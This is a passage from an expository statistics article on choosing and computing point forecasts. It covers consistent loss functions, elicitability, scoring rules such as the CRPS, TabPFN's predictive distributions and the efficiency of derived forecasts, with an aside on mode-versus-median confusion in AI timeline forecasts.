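Losses of this form are called Bregman functions. The last term is linear in the outcome y, so taking the expectation replaces y with the mean μ there. The slope of the expected loss is then ψ″(x)(x − μ). This is the slope for squared error multiplied by a factor that is never negative, so the minimum is still at the mean. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, among losses that are zero for a perfect forecast and vary smoothly with x, only Bregman functions always have their expected loss minimized at the mean.

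Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive outcomes, ψ(x) = −log x gives

$$L(x,y)=\frac{y}{x}-\log\frac{y}{x}-1,$$

which econometricians call QLIKE and use for forecasts of volatility. It depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. If the outcome is 1, QLIKE charges 0.19 for a forecast of 2 and 0.31 for a forecast of 0.5. Squared error charges 1 and 0.25, so the two losses disagree about which miss is worse, although the best report is the mean under both.

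The disagreement can change the ranking of poor forecasters. In Gneiting's simulation of an asset price that averages 1, the pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, had a lower squared error than the optimist, who always forecasts 5. QLIKE reverses their order. The part of its expected loss that depends on a constant forecast x is 1/x + log x, which is 17.0 for the pessimist and 1.8 for the optimist. The statistician, who reports the true mean, still beats both. Patton and Sheppard, whom Gneiting cites, recommend QLIKE for comparing volatility forecasts because statistical tests detect differences in accuracy more readily with it than with squared error.

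If the outcome y has a finite mean μ but infinite variance, every forecast x has infinite expected squared error. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, avoids this by dropping the term of the loss that depends only on y. For squared error, that term is y², which leaves x² − 2xy. The expectation of this remaining loss is x² − 2xμ, which is finite and is minimized at x = μ.

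Quantiles have a similar family. Take any increasing function g and let 1(x ≥ y) equal 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The loss

$$L(x,y)=\big(\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\alpha\big)\,\big(g(x)-g(y)\big)$$

is consistent for the α quantile. Statisticians call it generalised piecewise linear, because it is pinball loss applied to transformed values. The slope of its expectation is g′(x)(F(x) − α), again the familiar slope times a positive factor. With g(x) = x it is ordinary pinball loss, and with g(x) = log x it charges for the ratio between forecast and outcome. Under smoothness conditions like those for the mean, Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) showed that every consistent loss for a quantile has this form. The function g can level off for large values, which keeps the expected loss finite however heavy the distribution's tails are.

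### Summaries with no consistent loss of their own

A functional is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. Kent Osband found a necessary condition in his 1985 doctoral thesis: if two distributions have the same value t for the functional, a mixture of them must also have the value t. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two distributions generates the outcome. The expected loss under this mixture is the average of the expected losses under the two distributions, so if t minimises both, it also minimises their average.

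The variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has zero variance, as does one certain to be 10, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. So no loss function can make the variance the best single report for every distribution.

Conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, fails as well. Banks use it to measure how bad their worst losses would be. At the 90% level, it is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. In a numerical version of Gneiting's counterexample, portfolio A loses nothing with probability 90%, £20 with probability 5% and £100 with probability 5%. Portfolio B loses £40 with probability 90% and £60 with probability 10%. The worst tenth averages £60 for each. In an even mixture of the two, the worst tenth consists of 2.5% at £100, 5% at £60 and 2.5% at £40, for an average of £65. The average rises because some of B's £40 losses replace A's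 £20 losses in the worst tenth.

The mode passes Osband's test, since a mixture of two densities with the same highest point also peaks there. Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable, and Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that it is not for continuous outcomes. If some loss made the mode the best report, then for a smooth distribution that peaks at 0, reporting 0 would have a lower expected loss than reporting 5, by some definite margin. Adding an extremely tall, thin spike at 5 that holds a millionth of the probability, or less if necessary, moves the mode to 5 but hardly changes the expected losses, so 0 would remain the better report. With categories or whole numbers, a value needs substantial probability to be the mode, so this problem does not arise and zero-one loss works.

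Some of these summaries become elicitable if the forecaster reports a second number too. For the mean and variance together, Brehmer notes, a strictly consistent loss does exist. One can build it from squared errors. If the forecaster reports m for the mean and v for the variance, charge her

$$(m-y)^2+(v+m^2-y^2)^2.$$

The first term is smallest on average when m is the mean of Y. The second is smallest on average when v + m² is the mean of Y², which makes v the variance. The certain outcomes 0 and 10 are no longer a problem, because their means differ and the forecaster would report a different pair (m, v) for each.

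Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with value-at-risk, the finance term for a quantile. Once the 90% quantile q is known, expected shortfall is the ordinary mean of

$$q+\frac{(Y-q)_+}{0.1}.$$

The mean is £60 for both portfolios, but q is 0 for A and £40 for B. The joint result mattered to risk managers because neither measure was satisfactory alone. Value-at-risk is elicitable, but combining two portfolios can give a value-at-risk greater than the sum of the separate ones, as if diversification had added risk. Expected shortfall avoids that defect, but until the joint result there was no consistent way to compare forecasts of it. Expectiles above the mean are elicitable and also avoid the defect, as Brehmer points out.

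The midpoint of an 80% interval is half the sum of two quantiles, and Gneiting notes that such a sum is generally not elicitable. Anyone who wants the midpoint should ask for both ends of the interval and average them, since each end can be scored with its own pinball loss.

### Practical reasons to prefer one summary

The expected total of several items is the sum of their expected values, whether or not the items are related, but medians don't generally add up this way. Suppose a retailer sells a hundred products, and sales of each follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.65. The medians add up to 100, but expected total sales are about 165. If the products sell independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 22, so a budget based on the sum of the medians would be about three standard deviations too low. Anyone who will add forecasts across products,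 regions or months should ask for means.

Adding up high quantiles instead overestimates the same quantile of the total. The 90% quantile of each product's sales is 3.60, so the quantiles for a hundred products add up to 360. The 90% quantile of total sales is only a little over 190, because the products will not all have a very good week together. A retailer with a separate shelf for each product may need the individual quantiles, but she needs the distribution of the total to decide how large a delivery van to hire.

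The median suits a reader who wants even odds of a higher or lower outcome, and it can be converted directly from one scale to another. If a courier's median time for a route is two hours, the median speed is the distance divided by two hours, but the mean speed is not the distance divided by the mean time. Other quantiles convert in the same way as the median, although a high quantile of time becomes a low quantile of speed. The median also depends little on the far tail of the distribution, which forecasters usually know least about, but this is a disadvantage if rare large outcomes make up much of the total.

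The mode is useful when only an exact hit counts, as in naming the winner of an election. For quantities and sequences of events, the mode depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland describes a difficulty his team had when writing a detailed scenario of the future. If some "super crazy" event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for every month is that it doesn't happen, so a scenario built from these monthly outcomes would contain no such events. Yet over three years, if the months are independent, there is a 67% chance of at least one, and the most likely number is one.

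When later users' needs are unknown, it is safer to publish the predictive distribution, or at least several quantiles. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) shows that reducing a predictive distribution to its mean or mode can discard information that would make later statistical estimates more precise.

### Dates for events that may never happen

Forecasts of when something will happen often have no finite mean. If there is even a 1% chance that a planned railway will never open, the expected waiting time is infinite, however soon it would open otherwise.

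Suppose that, if the railway does open, the wait follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. The chance that it will have opened within t years is 0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/10)). This reaches one half at 12.5 years, which is the median when "never" counts as later than any date. With g(t) = t/(1 + t), the generalised piecewise linear loss is finite even if the railway never opens, because g approaches 1 as t grows.

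Some forecasters report the mean wait if the event happens, which here is ten years. This is earlier than the median because it ignores the 30% chance of "never", so they should state that chance alongside it. A planner who cares only about the next fifty years can count any longer wait as fifty, which makes the mean finite, at about 22 years, but dependent on the limit she chooses. If "never" had a probability above one half, the median would be "never", but the forecaster could still give the probability of opening by a stated date. With the 30% chance of "never" used here, the probability of opening within twenty years is 61%. A probability is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 or 0, so it always exists, and squared error is consistent for it.

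Distributions for arrival dates also tend to have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the mode. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how readers can confuse the two. In the story, AI systems automate their own development during 2027 and far surpass human abilities within about a year. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Looking back in the AXRP interview, Lifland said the whole team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years, "or close to the modal year".

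In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post* among the newspapers that had compared the team's old modal year, 2027, with newer medians or model outputs. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Comparing Lifland's new median with 2027 suggests a delay of about eight years, but his median had moved by about three and a half. The AI Futures Project conceded that the mistake was tricky to avoid because it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

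Some of the articles used a third kind of number, the date the team's model gives when every input is set to its median. This can differ considerably from the median of the dates the model gives when the inputs vary.

The team's expectations have since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If "likely" means a probability above one half, 2027 is both their modal and median year for its arrival.

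## Fitting the distribution and computing the number

After choosing a loss function, a forecaster still needs a predictive distribution. She chooses its form and the score used to fit it, then finds the number with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. Each step can noticeably change the forecast, even with the same data and loss.

### Five forms of predictive distribution

The most traditional form is a parametric family, such as the normal, lognormal or gamma, whose parameters depend on known facts like price and season. Two or three parameters can be estimated from little data, and the formula gives probabilities even for values nobody has yet observed, but those probabilities come from the assumed shape. For example, a normal distribution and a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation, give almost the same chance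 of an outcome more than two standard deviations above the mean, 2.3% and 2.4%. The chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is one in 3.5 million under the normal and about one in 950 under the t. The 99.9% quantile is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean under the normal and 5.1 under the t.

A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions. The spare-parts shop could use one component for weeks without a sale, one for ordinary weeks and one for the garage's bulk orders. A mixture can have several peaks, but the component with the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all the probability in the far tail, and there are few observations from which to estimate its parameters. Maximum likelihood can also fail, because the likelihood goes to infinity if a normal component is centred on a single observation and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. Software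 usually prevents this by setting a minimum standard deviation.

A quantile grid lists the values that the outcome stays below with probability 10%, 20% and so on. Mindful Modeler's *Regression should predict full distributions* describes a water supply forecast made this way, with separate models trained for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Because the models are trained separately, the estimated 90% quantile can fall below the median, and the forecaster then has to sort the values. A grid doesn't assume an overall shape for the distribution, but it contains no information beyond its outermost levels, so the forecaster must add an assumption about the tails to compute a mean.

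The forecaster can also divide the range of outcomes into bins and estimate a probability for each, as Prior Labs' neural network TabPFN does. Its developers train it on synthetic tables of data, and it can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Prior Labs explains that the density is uniform inside each bin, and that the bins are narrow where outcomes are common and wide in the tails. The developers fix the bin borders before training, and TabPFN rescales them to the mean and standard deviation of the user's outcomes, so one enormous outcome widens every bin.

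Bins can represent two peaks or a long tail without a formula for the distribution's shape. However, assuming uniform density within a wide outer bin can misstate the mean. Suppose the last bin runs from 12 to 36 and holds 5% of the probability. Its midpoint is 24, so it contributes 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 to the mean. If outcomes in that range cluster near the lower end and average 16, the contribution should be 0.8. Some networks smooth the steps between bins with normal curves, but the outer bins are still estimated from little data.

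Finally, a model may supply draws, which are simulated outcomes. Weather ensembles, Bayesian simulations and many generative neural networks produce them. Draws make totals easy to compute. A retailer who simulates a hundred products jointly can add up their sales in each simulated week to get draws of total sales. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate from draws. With 100 independent draws, for example, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the 99% quantile.

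In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) surveyed probabilistic forecasting methods and tested representative ones on several kinds of data. None was best in every setting. The amount of data matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) compared pretrained networks with parametric families, mixtures, quantile models and binned models on 39 datasets, ranking the methods on each dataset by an estimate of the squared distance between the fitted and true densities.

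With 50 rows of data, two versions of TabPFN had the best average ranks, 2.2 and 2.3. A regularised Student t regression came third at 6.6, just ahead of TabICL, another pretrained network, which outputs quantiles, at 7.0. With 1,000 rows, the three pretrained networks took the top three places, and the best other method had an average rank of 8.4. At 20,000 rows, on the 16 datasets large enough, the gap was narrower: the best other method had an average rank of 4.4, against 2.7 for the leader.

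TabPFN's lead more likely comes from pretraining than from predicting bins. Izbicki and Rodrigues also trained an ordinary network from scratch to predict bins, and at 1,000 rows it averaged 9.1, level with a set of boosted trees that predicted quantiles. The pretrained networks were less dominant on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. On some datasets with many rows, networks trained for the task did better.

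### Scores for fitting a whole distribution

Fitting any of these forms requires a score that compares a distribution with a single outcome. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density and y the outcome. Minimising its average over past cases is the same as maximising the likelihood. The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a binned forecast that puts most of its probability in the wrong bin gets the same score whether that bin is next to the correct one or at the other end of the range.

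The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1(y\le x)\big)^2dx=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

The first form takes the gap, at every threshold x, between the forecast probability of staying at or below x and what happened (1 if the outcome was at or below x, 0 if not), and adds up the squared gaps. In the second, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the forecast is ten equally likely values: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 30. If the outcome is 5, the average absolute error of these values is 5. Two values picked at random, with replacement, differ by 7.36 on average, so the CRPS is 5 − 7.36/2 = 1.32. For a forecast that puts all its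 probability on one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels α from 0 to 1. The average pinball loss over a finite set of levels therefore approximates half the CRPS, and it is the natural loss for training a model that outputs a quantile grid.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other distribution does worse. The logarithmic score and the CRPS are both strictly proper under mild conditions on the distributions. They lead to the same fit if data are unlimited and the fitted family contains the true distribution, but otherwise they can lead to quite different fits.

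When a distribution suits the data badly, the fitting method can change the forecasts a lot. Suppose the same ten numbers are ten weeks of sales, and the forecaster fits a normal distribution to them, which is a poor fit. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 8.3, while minimising the average CRPS gives about 4.9 and 4.3. The forecast for squared error is the mean, so it is 7 under the first method and 4.9 under the second. The 90% quantile is 17.6 under the first and 10.4 under the second.

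Most of the gap comes from the week with 30 sales. Under a normal distribution, the logarithmic score's penalty for an outcome far from the mean grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS penalty grows roughly in proportion to the distance. More generally, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell and Knoll, 2026) explains that surprising observations can dominate a fit under the logarithmic score because its slope has no upper limit as the density at the outcome approaches zero, whereas the slope of the CRPS is bounded.

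Even when outcomes really are normal and the family is right, the CRPS estimate of the mean has about 5% more variance than the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples (the exact ratio is π/3). Lower sensitivity to outliers can be worth that small increase, but not for a shop that needs the mean and really does sell 30 units now and then, because those sales count toward the mean.

### Is it best to train on the score that matters?

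Landsgesell and Knoll tested the effect of the training score on a version of TabPFN that had also had some training on real data. They fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training, with one of many scores in each version. One group of scores was the energy family, which replaces the distances in the second form of the CRPS with distances raised to a power β:

$$\mathbb E|X-y|^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|^\beta.$$

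At β = 1 this score is the CRPS. A higher β gives large misses more weight, and at β = 2 the score becomes the squared error of the mean and no longer depends on the rest of the distribution.

The choice of β can change which of two fixed forecasts ranks higher. In an invented example with five models, one is always 0.1 too high, and another is perfect except on a narrow stretch where it is 2 too high. The second ranks first at β = 0.2 and fourth at β = 2. In tests of models fine-tuned at different values of β, the one tuned at β = 0.5 was among the best at every β tested, and those tuned at higher values were not consistently the best at the β used to tune them.

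The results come from a benchmark in *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026). They split each of 101 datasets into five parts and used each part once as test data, with at most 2,400 rows for training and 600 for testing. They ranked 51 models on each dataset and averaged the ranks. The table below gives the average ranks of some versions of the same TabPFN model, where lower is better.

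| Score used for fine-tuning | Average rank on 90% interval score | Average rank on root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked logarithmic score | 10.68 | 12.65 |
| CRPS | 13.69 | 15.81 |
| 90% interval score | 15.53 | 20.23 |
| Squared error | 15.88 | 14.10 |
| No fine-tuning | 17.80 | 19.27 |

The continuous ranked logarithmic score resembles the CRPS but applies a logarithmic penalty at each threshold. The 90% interval score is the width of the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles, plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. This equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for those two quantiles, so the score directly measures their accuracy as point forecasts.

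Fine-tuning on the interval score improved the model's interval score, but eleven of the other nineteen fine-tuned versions improved it more. The version fine-tuned on squared error had the second-lowest root mean squared error of the twenty, behind the one fine-tuned on the continuous ranked logarithmic score. Landsgesell and Knoll report that tuning on squared error lowered root mean squared error by about 1% on average.

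Matching the training score to the evaluation score did help in other cases. In the benchmark's March 2026 edition, which has 97 datasets, fine-tuning a newer TabICL model on the CRPS improved its average CRPS rank from 12.00 to 9.44 without improving its logarithmic score.

These gaps are small. By the formula Landsgesell and colleagues use, the benchmark's significance test separates two models only if their average ranks differ by roughly eight, and no two fine-tuned versions in the table differ by that much on the interval score. The typical differences in the scores themselves are negligible by the usual standard for effect sizes. The experiments therefore do not establish that one training score is best, but they show that matching the training score to the final score does not guarantee the best result.

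Landsgesell and Knoll suggest that the score interacts with training length and the model's capacity and settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes. Another possible factor is that the interval score depends on only two quantiles, so it is the same wherever an outcome falls inside the interval, while scores for the whole distribution also depend on the outcome's position there. A forecaster can choose the training score like any other setting, by fitting the model with two or three scores and keeping the fit with the lowest target loss on held-out data.

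### Closed forms

Once the distribution is ready, a formula sometimes gives the answer at once. If the fitted distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean and median are μ, and each quantile is μ plus a fixed number of standard deviations. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with those parameters, several of the optimal forecasts have the form

$$\hat x=e^{\mu+c\sigma^2},$$

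where c is −1 for absolute percentage error, 0 for absolute error, ½ for squared error and 1 for relative error. The optimal forecasts fan out as σ grows. With σ = 0.2 the relative-error optimum is 8% above the percentage-error optimum, and with σ = 1 it is more than seven times as large.

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the component means, but its median generally isn't the weighted average of the component medians. For example, if a mixture gives weight 0.7 to a normal distribution centred on 0 and weight 0.3 to one centred on 10, both with standard deviation 1, its mean is 3 but its median is only 0.57, because most of the probability belongs to the lower component. The mixture's cumulative probability F(x) is the weighted average of the components' cumulative probabilities, so a computer can find the median by repeatedly halving an interval to solve F(x) = 0.5.

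### Minimising average loss over draws

When no formula is available, the forecaster can take m draws y₁, …, yₘ from the predictive distribution and replace the expected loss by an average:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L(x,y_i).$$

This works for any loss, including one the forecaster wrote herself in pounds. If the average loss has only one local minimum, a standard one-dimensional search finds it. Otherwise, she can evaluate the average loss on a fine grid of candidate forecasts and choose the lowest. She should use the same draws for every candidate, because fresh draws would add noise to each comparison.

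For the common losses, you can find the best forecast by sorting or averaging the draws. Suppose a model's ten draws for next week's sales are again 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 30. They add up to 70, so the best forecast under squared error is their mean, 7. Under absolute error, the best forecast is a median, which can be any number from 3 to 4 because five draws are 3 or lower and five are 4 or higher.

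To minimize average percentage error, the forecaster weights each draw y by 1/y and takes the weighted median. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.333, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.033, which add up to 3.358. Starting from the smallest draw, the running total is 1, then 1.5, then 2, so it passes half the total (1.679) at the third draw. That draw has a value of 2, which is the best forecast. Its average percentage error is 53%, compared with 161% for the mean.

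For relative error, each draw's weight is its own value. The weights total 70, and half of that is 35. The running total is 28 after the draw of 8 and 40 after the draw of 12, so the best forecast is 12.

These answers differ in how much they depend on the largest draw. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if the draw of 30 had been 300.

| Loss | Calculation | Best forecast | Best forecast with 300 in place of 30 |
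|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | median weighted by 1/y | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute error | median | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Squared error | mean | 7 | 34 |
| Relative error | median weighted by y | 12 | 300 |
| Pinball, α = 0.9 | 90% quantile | 12 to 30 | 12 to 300 |

A weighted median isn't always robust to extreme draws. Under relative error, the draw of 300 has more weight than the other nine together, so it becomes the forecast. Percentage error is sensitive to very small draws. If the smallest draw had been 0.1 instead of 1, its weight would have been 10, and the best forecast would have dropped from 2 to 0.1.

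### How many draws are enough?

Two batches of draws from the same distribution give slightly different forecasts. In the lognormal example from earlier sections, the median is 1, the mean is 1.65 and the 90% quantile is 3.60. With 100 independent draws, their standard errors are about 0.13, 0.22 and 0.62, respectively. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of draws, so with 10,000 draws they are a tenth as large.

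The extra loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because expected loss changes little near its minimum. Under squared error, using the average of m draws instead of the exact mean raises the expected loss by a fraction 1/m. With 100 draws, the increase is 1% for the mean and about 2% for the 90% quantile in the lognormal example. These increases reflect only simulation error, and more draws do not correct errors in the distribution itself.

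Estimating the mean takes many more draws when the distribution has heavy tails. In the lognormal example, the top 1% of outcomes account for 9% of the mean. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2 instead of 1, they account for 37%, and a handful of draws largely determines the estimate. When the true mean is infinite, as in West's example of log sales with a Student t distribution, the average of any batch of draws is still finite, so a single run won't reveal the problem. But the average tends to climb as the forecaster adds draws. Repeating the calculation with ten times as many draws is an easy check.

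### Computing from quantiles and bins

Averaging a quantile grid as if it were a set of draws can give the wrong mean, because the grid leaves out the tails. In the lognormal example, averaging the nine deciles from 10% to 90% gives 1.33, which is 19% below the mean. Averaging the quantiles at 101 levels spaced evenly from 1% to 99% gives 1.57, still 5% too low. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the average over the same 101 levels is nearly 30% too low.

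The omissions at the two ends cancel if the distribution is symmetric. If it is skewed, choosing better levels reduces the bias. For example, dividing the probability into 101 equal slices and using the midpoint of each puts the outermost levels at about 0.5% and 99.5%, which reduces the bias in the first lognormal example to under 2%. For a distribution with a heavier tail, the forecaster has to fit a formula to the part beyond the last quantile.

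Bins cover the whole of their range, so they avoid this particular bias. The mean is the sum of each bin's midpoint times its probability, and a quantile comes from adding up probabilities until the total reaches the required level and then moving a proportionate distance into the next bin. The optimum for percentage error is almost as easy. If bin k runs from b to c, with both borders positive, and holds probability p, its weight under 1/y is

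$$\frac{p}{c-b}\,\log\frac{c}{b}.$$

The forecaster adds these weights from the lowest bin upwards and stops where the running total reaches half. Converting a distribution from one form to another can introduce errors. Izbicki and Rodrigues turned TabPFN's bins into a smooth density by interpolating between bin centres on 200 evenly spaced points, and they obtained a density from TabICL's quantiles by interpolating and then differentiating. A forecaster who needs only one number can usually skip the conversion and use the original output.

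### TabPFN's recipe for percentage error

TabPFN reports the mean by default. Quantiles take no extra computing time, as Mindful Modeler points out, because the network calculates the distribution anyway. For other losses, the *Regression* page of Prior Labs' TabPFN documentation gives a short program, with percentage error as the example.

The program computes 101 quantiles, at evenly spaced levels from 0.01 to 0.99, and uses them both as equally likely outcomes and as candidate forecasts. For each candidate, it averages the percentage error over all 101 outcomes, and it reports the candidate with the lowest average. To avoid dividing by zero, it replaces any denominator smaller than one millionth with one millionth.

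This is the weighted median of the ten-draw example, found by trying every value. Limiting the candidates to the quantiles is harmless for percentage error, because one of them always attains the minimum. It would matter if a user switched the program to squared error. With the ten draws above, the program would then report 8, the draw closest to the mean of 7. In a distribution with two well-separated peaks, the mean could fall between them, far from every candidate.

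For a well-behaved distribution, the missing tails have little effect on the expected percentage error. In the lognormal example, the recipe gives 0.395 instead of the exact optimum of 0.368, which raises the expected percentage error from 68.3% to 68.4%. The omission matters more for losses that depend on the far tail. No forecast from this program can exceed the 99% quantile, so the forecast would be too low for a user who needs the 99.8% quantile because her shortages cost 500 times as much per unit as her leftovers.

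The program also returns an answer when no optimum exists, as happens under percentage error in Gneiting's simulated asset market. Given the exact distribution of a day's price in that market, the program would return the 1% quantile, the lowest candidate, because its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other 100 values. Starting the grid at 0.1% instead of 1% would make the forecast about 100 times smaller.

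Zeros cause a related problem. If one of the 101 values is zero, that value alone pushes the average error of any forecast above 0.0001 past 100%, so the program reports zero or a number very close to it. The floor of one millionth means a penalty of a million per unit forecast when nothing sells, which is unlikely to match anyone's actual loss. The floor's effect also depends on the units, since sales in thousands reach it sooner than sales in single items. A user whose outcomes include zeros would do better to write her own penalty for them into the loss.

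The program computes the forecast as if TabPFN's distribution were correct. Prior Labs calls the result the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is true under that distribution, apart from the approximations above. In its guide to the distribution, the company recommends checking calibration on held-out data before relying on the intervals, and warns that the network does not flag inputs far outside the range of its training data.

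## Why a fitted distribution can give a more accurate number

Suppose a forecaster has chosen a family of distributions that contains the true one. With unlimited data, her derived forecast and a direct forecast would agree, as long as the direct formula is flexible enough to express the right answer. With fifty or five hundred records, each forecast misses the ideal number by an amount that depends on which records she happened to get. The method whose forecast varies less from sample to sample is more accurate on average.

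### The limit on accuracy

As the forecaster varies a parameter θ, the likelihood of her data changes. If a small change in θ makes the data much less probable, they pin θ down closely. Fisher information measures this sensitivity for one observation:

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(Y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean μ is (Y − μ)/σ², and its average square, the Fisher information, is 1/σ². A less noisy observation therefore provides more information about the mean.

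C. R. Rao in 1945 and Harald Cramér in 1946 published a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors average zero. With n independent observations, the limit is 1/(nI(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation about the parameter θ. For the mean of a normal distribution, the limit is σ²/n, which the sample average attains. Maximum likelihood attains the limit in large samples if the assumed family is correct and its density varies smoothly with θ. Statisticians call such an estimator efficient.

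The forecaster wants a point forecast g(θ), such as a quantile, more than she wants θ itself. Close to the true value, a smooth function is almost a straight line:

$$g(\hat\theta)\approx g(\theta)+g'(\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta).$$

By the delta method, the variance of the forecast is therefore about g′(θ)² times the variance of θ̂. The Cramér-Rao limit for estimating g(θ) is the limit for θ multiplied by the same factor, so the derived forecast attains its limit, as θ̂ does. This holds for every target loss whose optimal forecast varies smoothly with the parameters. Apart from some contrived estimators, a direct forecast can match the derived one in large samples but cannot beat it.

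Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the argument to decisions in general. They study regret, the extra expected loss of a decision compared with the ideal one, and show that it is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the parameters. If the family is correct, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the derived, integrated and direct methods alike. The derived method ranks first and the direct method last, and this ranking holds for the whole distribution of regret, not just its average. For any threshold, regret under the derived method is no more likely to exceed it than regret under either of the other methods.

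These results apply to large samples. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite research on "operational statistics", which improves on maximum likelihood in small samples by using the structure of a particular problem. As the sample grows, its solutions typically converge to the traditional ones.

### How much accuracy is at stake

To forecast a quantile directly, the forecaster finds the value below which a share α of her records fall. The share of n records below the true quantile q has a variance of α(1 − α)/n. Dividing by the squared density at q converts an error in the share into an error in the outcome's own units, so the direct forecast has a variance of about

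$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n\,f(q)^2}.$$

Where the density is low, as in a tail, a small error in the share becomes a large error in the forecast.

For normal data, the derived forecast of a quantile is μ̂ + zσ̂, where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. The estimates μ̂ and σ̂ are uncorrelated and have variances of σ²/n and σ²/(2n), so the delta method gives the forecast a variance of (1 + z²/2)σ²/n. The table compares this variance with that of the direct estimate, in multiples of σ²/n.

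| Forecast | Direct | From the fitted normal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 90% quantile | 2.92 | 1.82 | 1.60 |
| 99% quantile | 13.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% quantile | 88 | 5.8 | 15 |

The ratio of the direct estimate's variance to the fitted estimate's variance is the factor by which a direct forecaster would have to increase her data to match the fitted estimate's accuracy. A normal distribution fitted to fifty records estimates the 90% quantile as accurately as a direct estimate from eighty. For the median, the ratio is exactly π/2. The fitted normal uses every record's distance from the centre, while the sample median depends on the order of the records and ignores most of those distances. Fitting a normal doesn't improve the estimate of the mean, because the sample average is already the maximum likelihood estimate.

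A large difference in variance can make only a small difference in cost, because expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. For a quantile of normal data, sampling error raises the expected pinball loss by a fraction of about V/(2n), where V is the multiple in the table. The stationer who orders calendars once a year needs the 75% quantile of demand, for which V is 1.86 if she estimates it directly and 1.23 if she fits a normal. If she has twenty years of records and demand has been steady, direct estimation adds about £2.36 to her minimum expected cost of £50.80, and fitting a normal adds about £1.56, which is 80p a year less.

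Fitting a distribution helps more when a model has many coefficients. Suppose a linear formula has 20 coefficients, there are 500 records to fit it to, and the noise is normal and equally large in every case. Training the formula directly for the 90% quantile means estimating all 20 coefficients from pinball loss, which raises the expected loss by about 5.8% over the ideal. Fitting the mean by least squares and estimating a single standard deviation from all 500 errors raises it by only about 2.1%, because the quantile's distance above the mean, which is the hard part to estimate, is then the same number for every case.

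Skewness creates a gain even for the mean. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation s, the variances of the two estimates of the mean, each as a multiple of the squared mean divided by n, are

$$e^{s^2}-1\ \text{ for the sample average}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s^2+\tfrac12 s^4\ \text{ from the fitted lognormal.}$$

The second expression is the first two terms of the first one's series expansion, so the two are almost equal when s is small. The sample average has only 1% more variance than the fitted estimate at s = 0.5 and 15% more at s = 1, but 4.5 times as much at s = 2. At that spread, the sample average depends on whether a few enormous outcomes turned up, while the fitted lognormal's estimate of their frequency comes from the spread of the ordinary ones.

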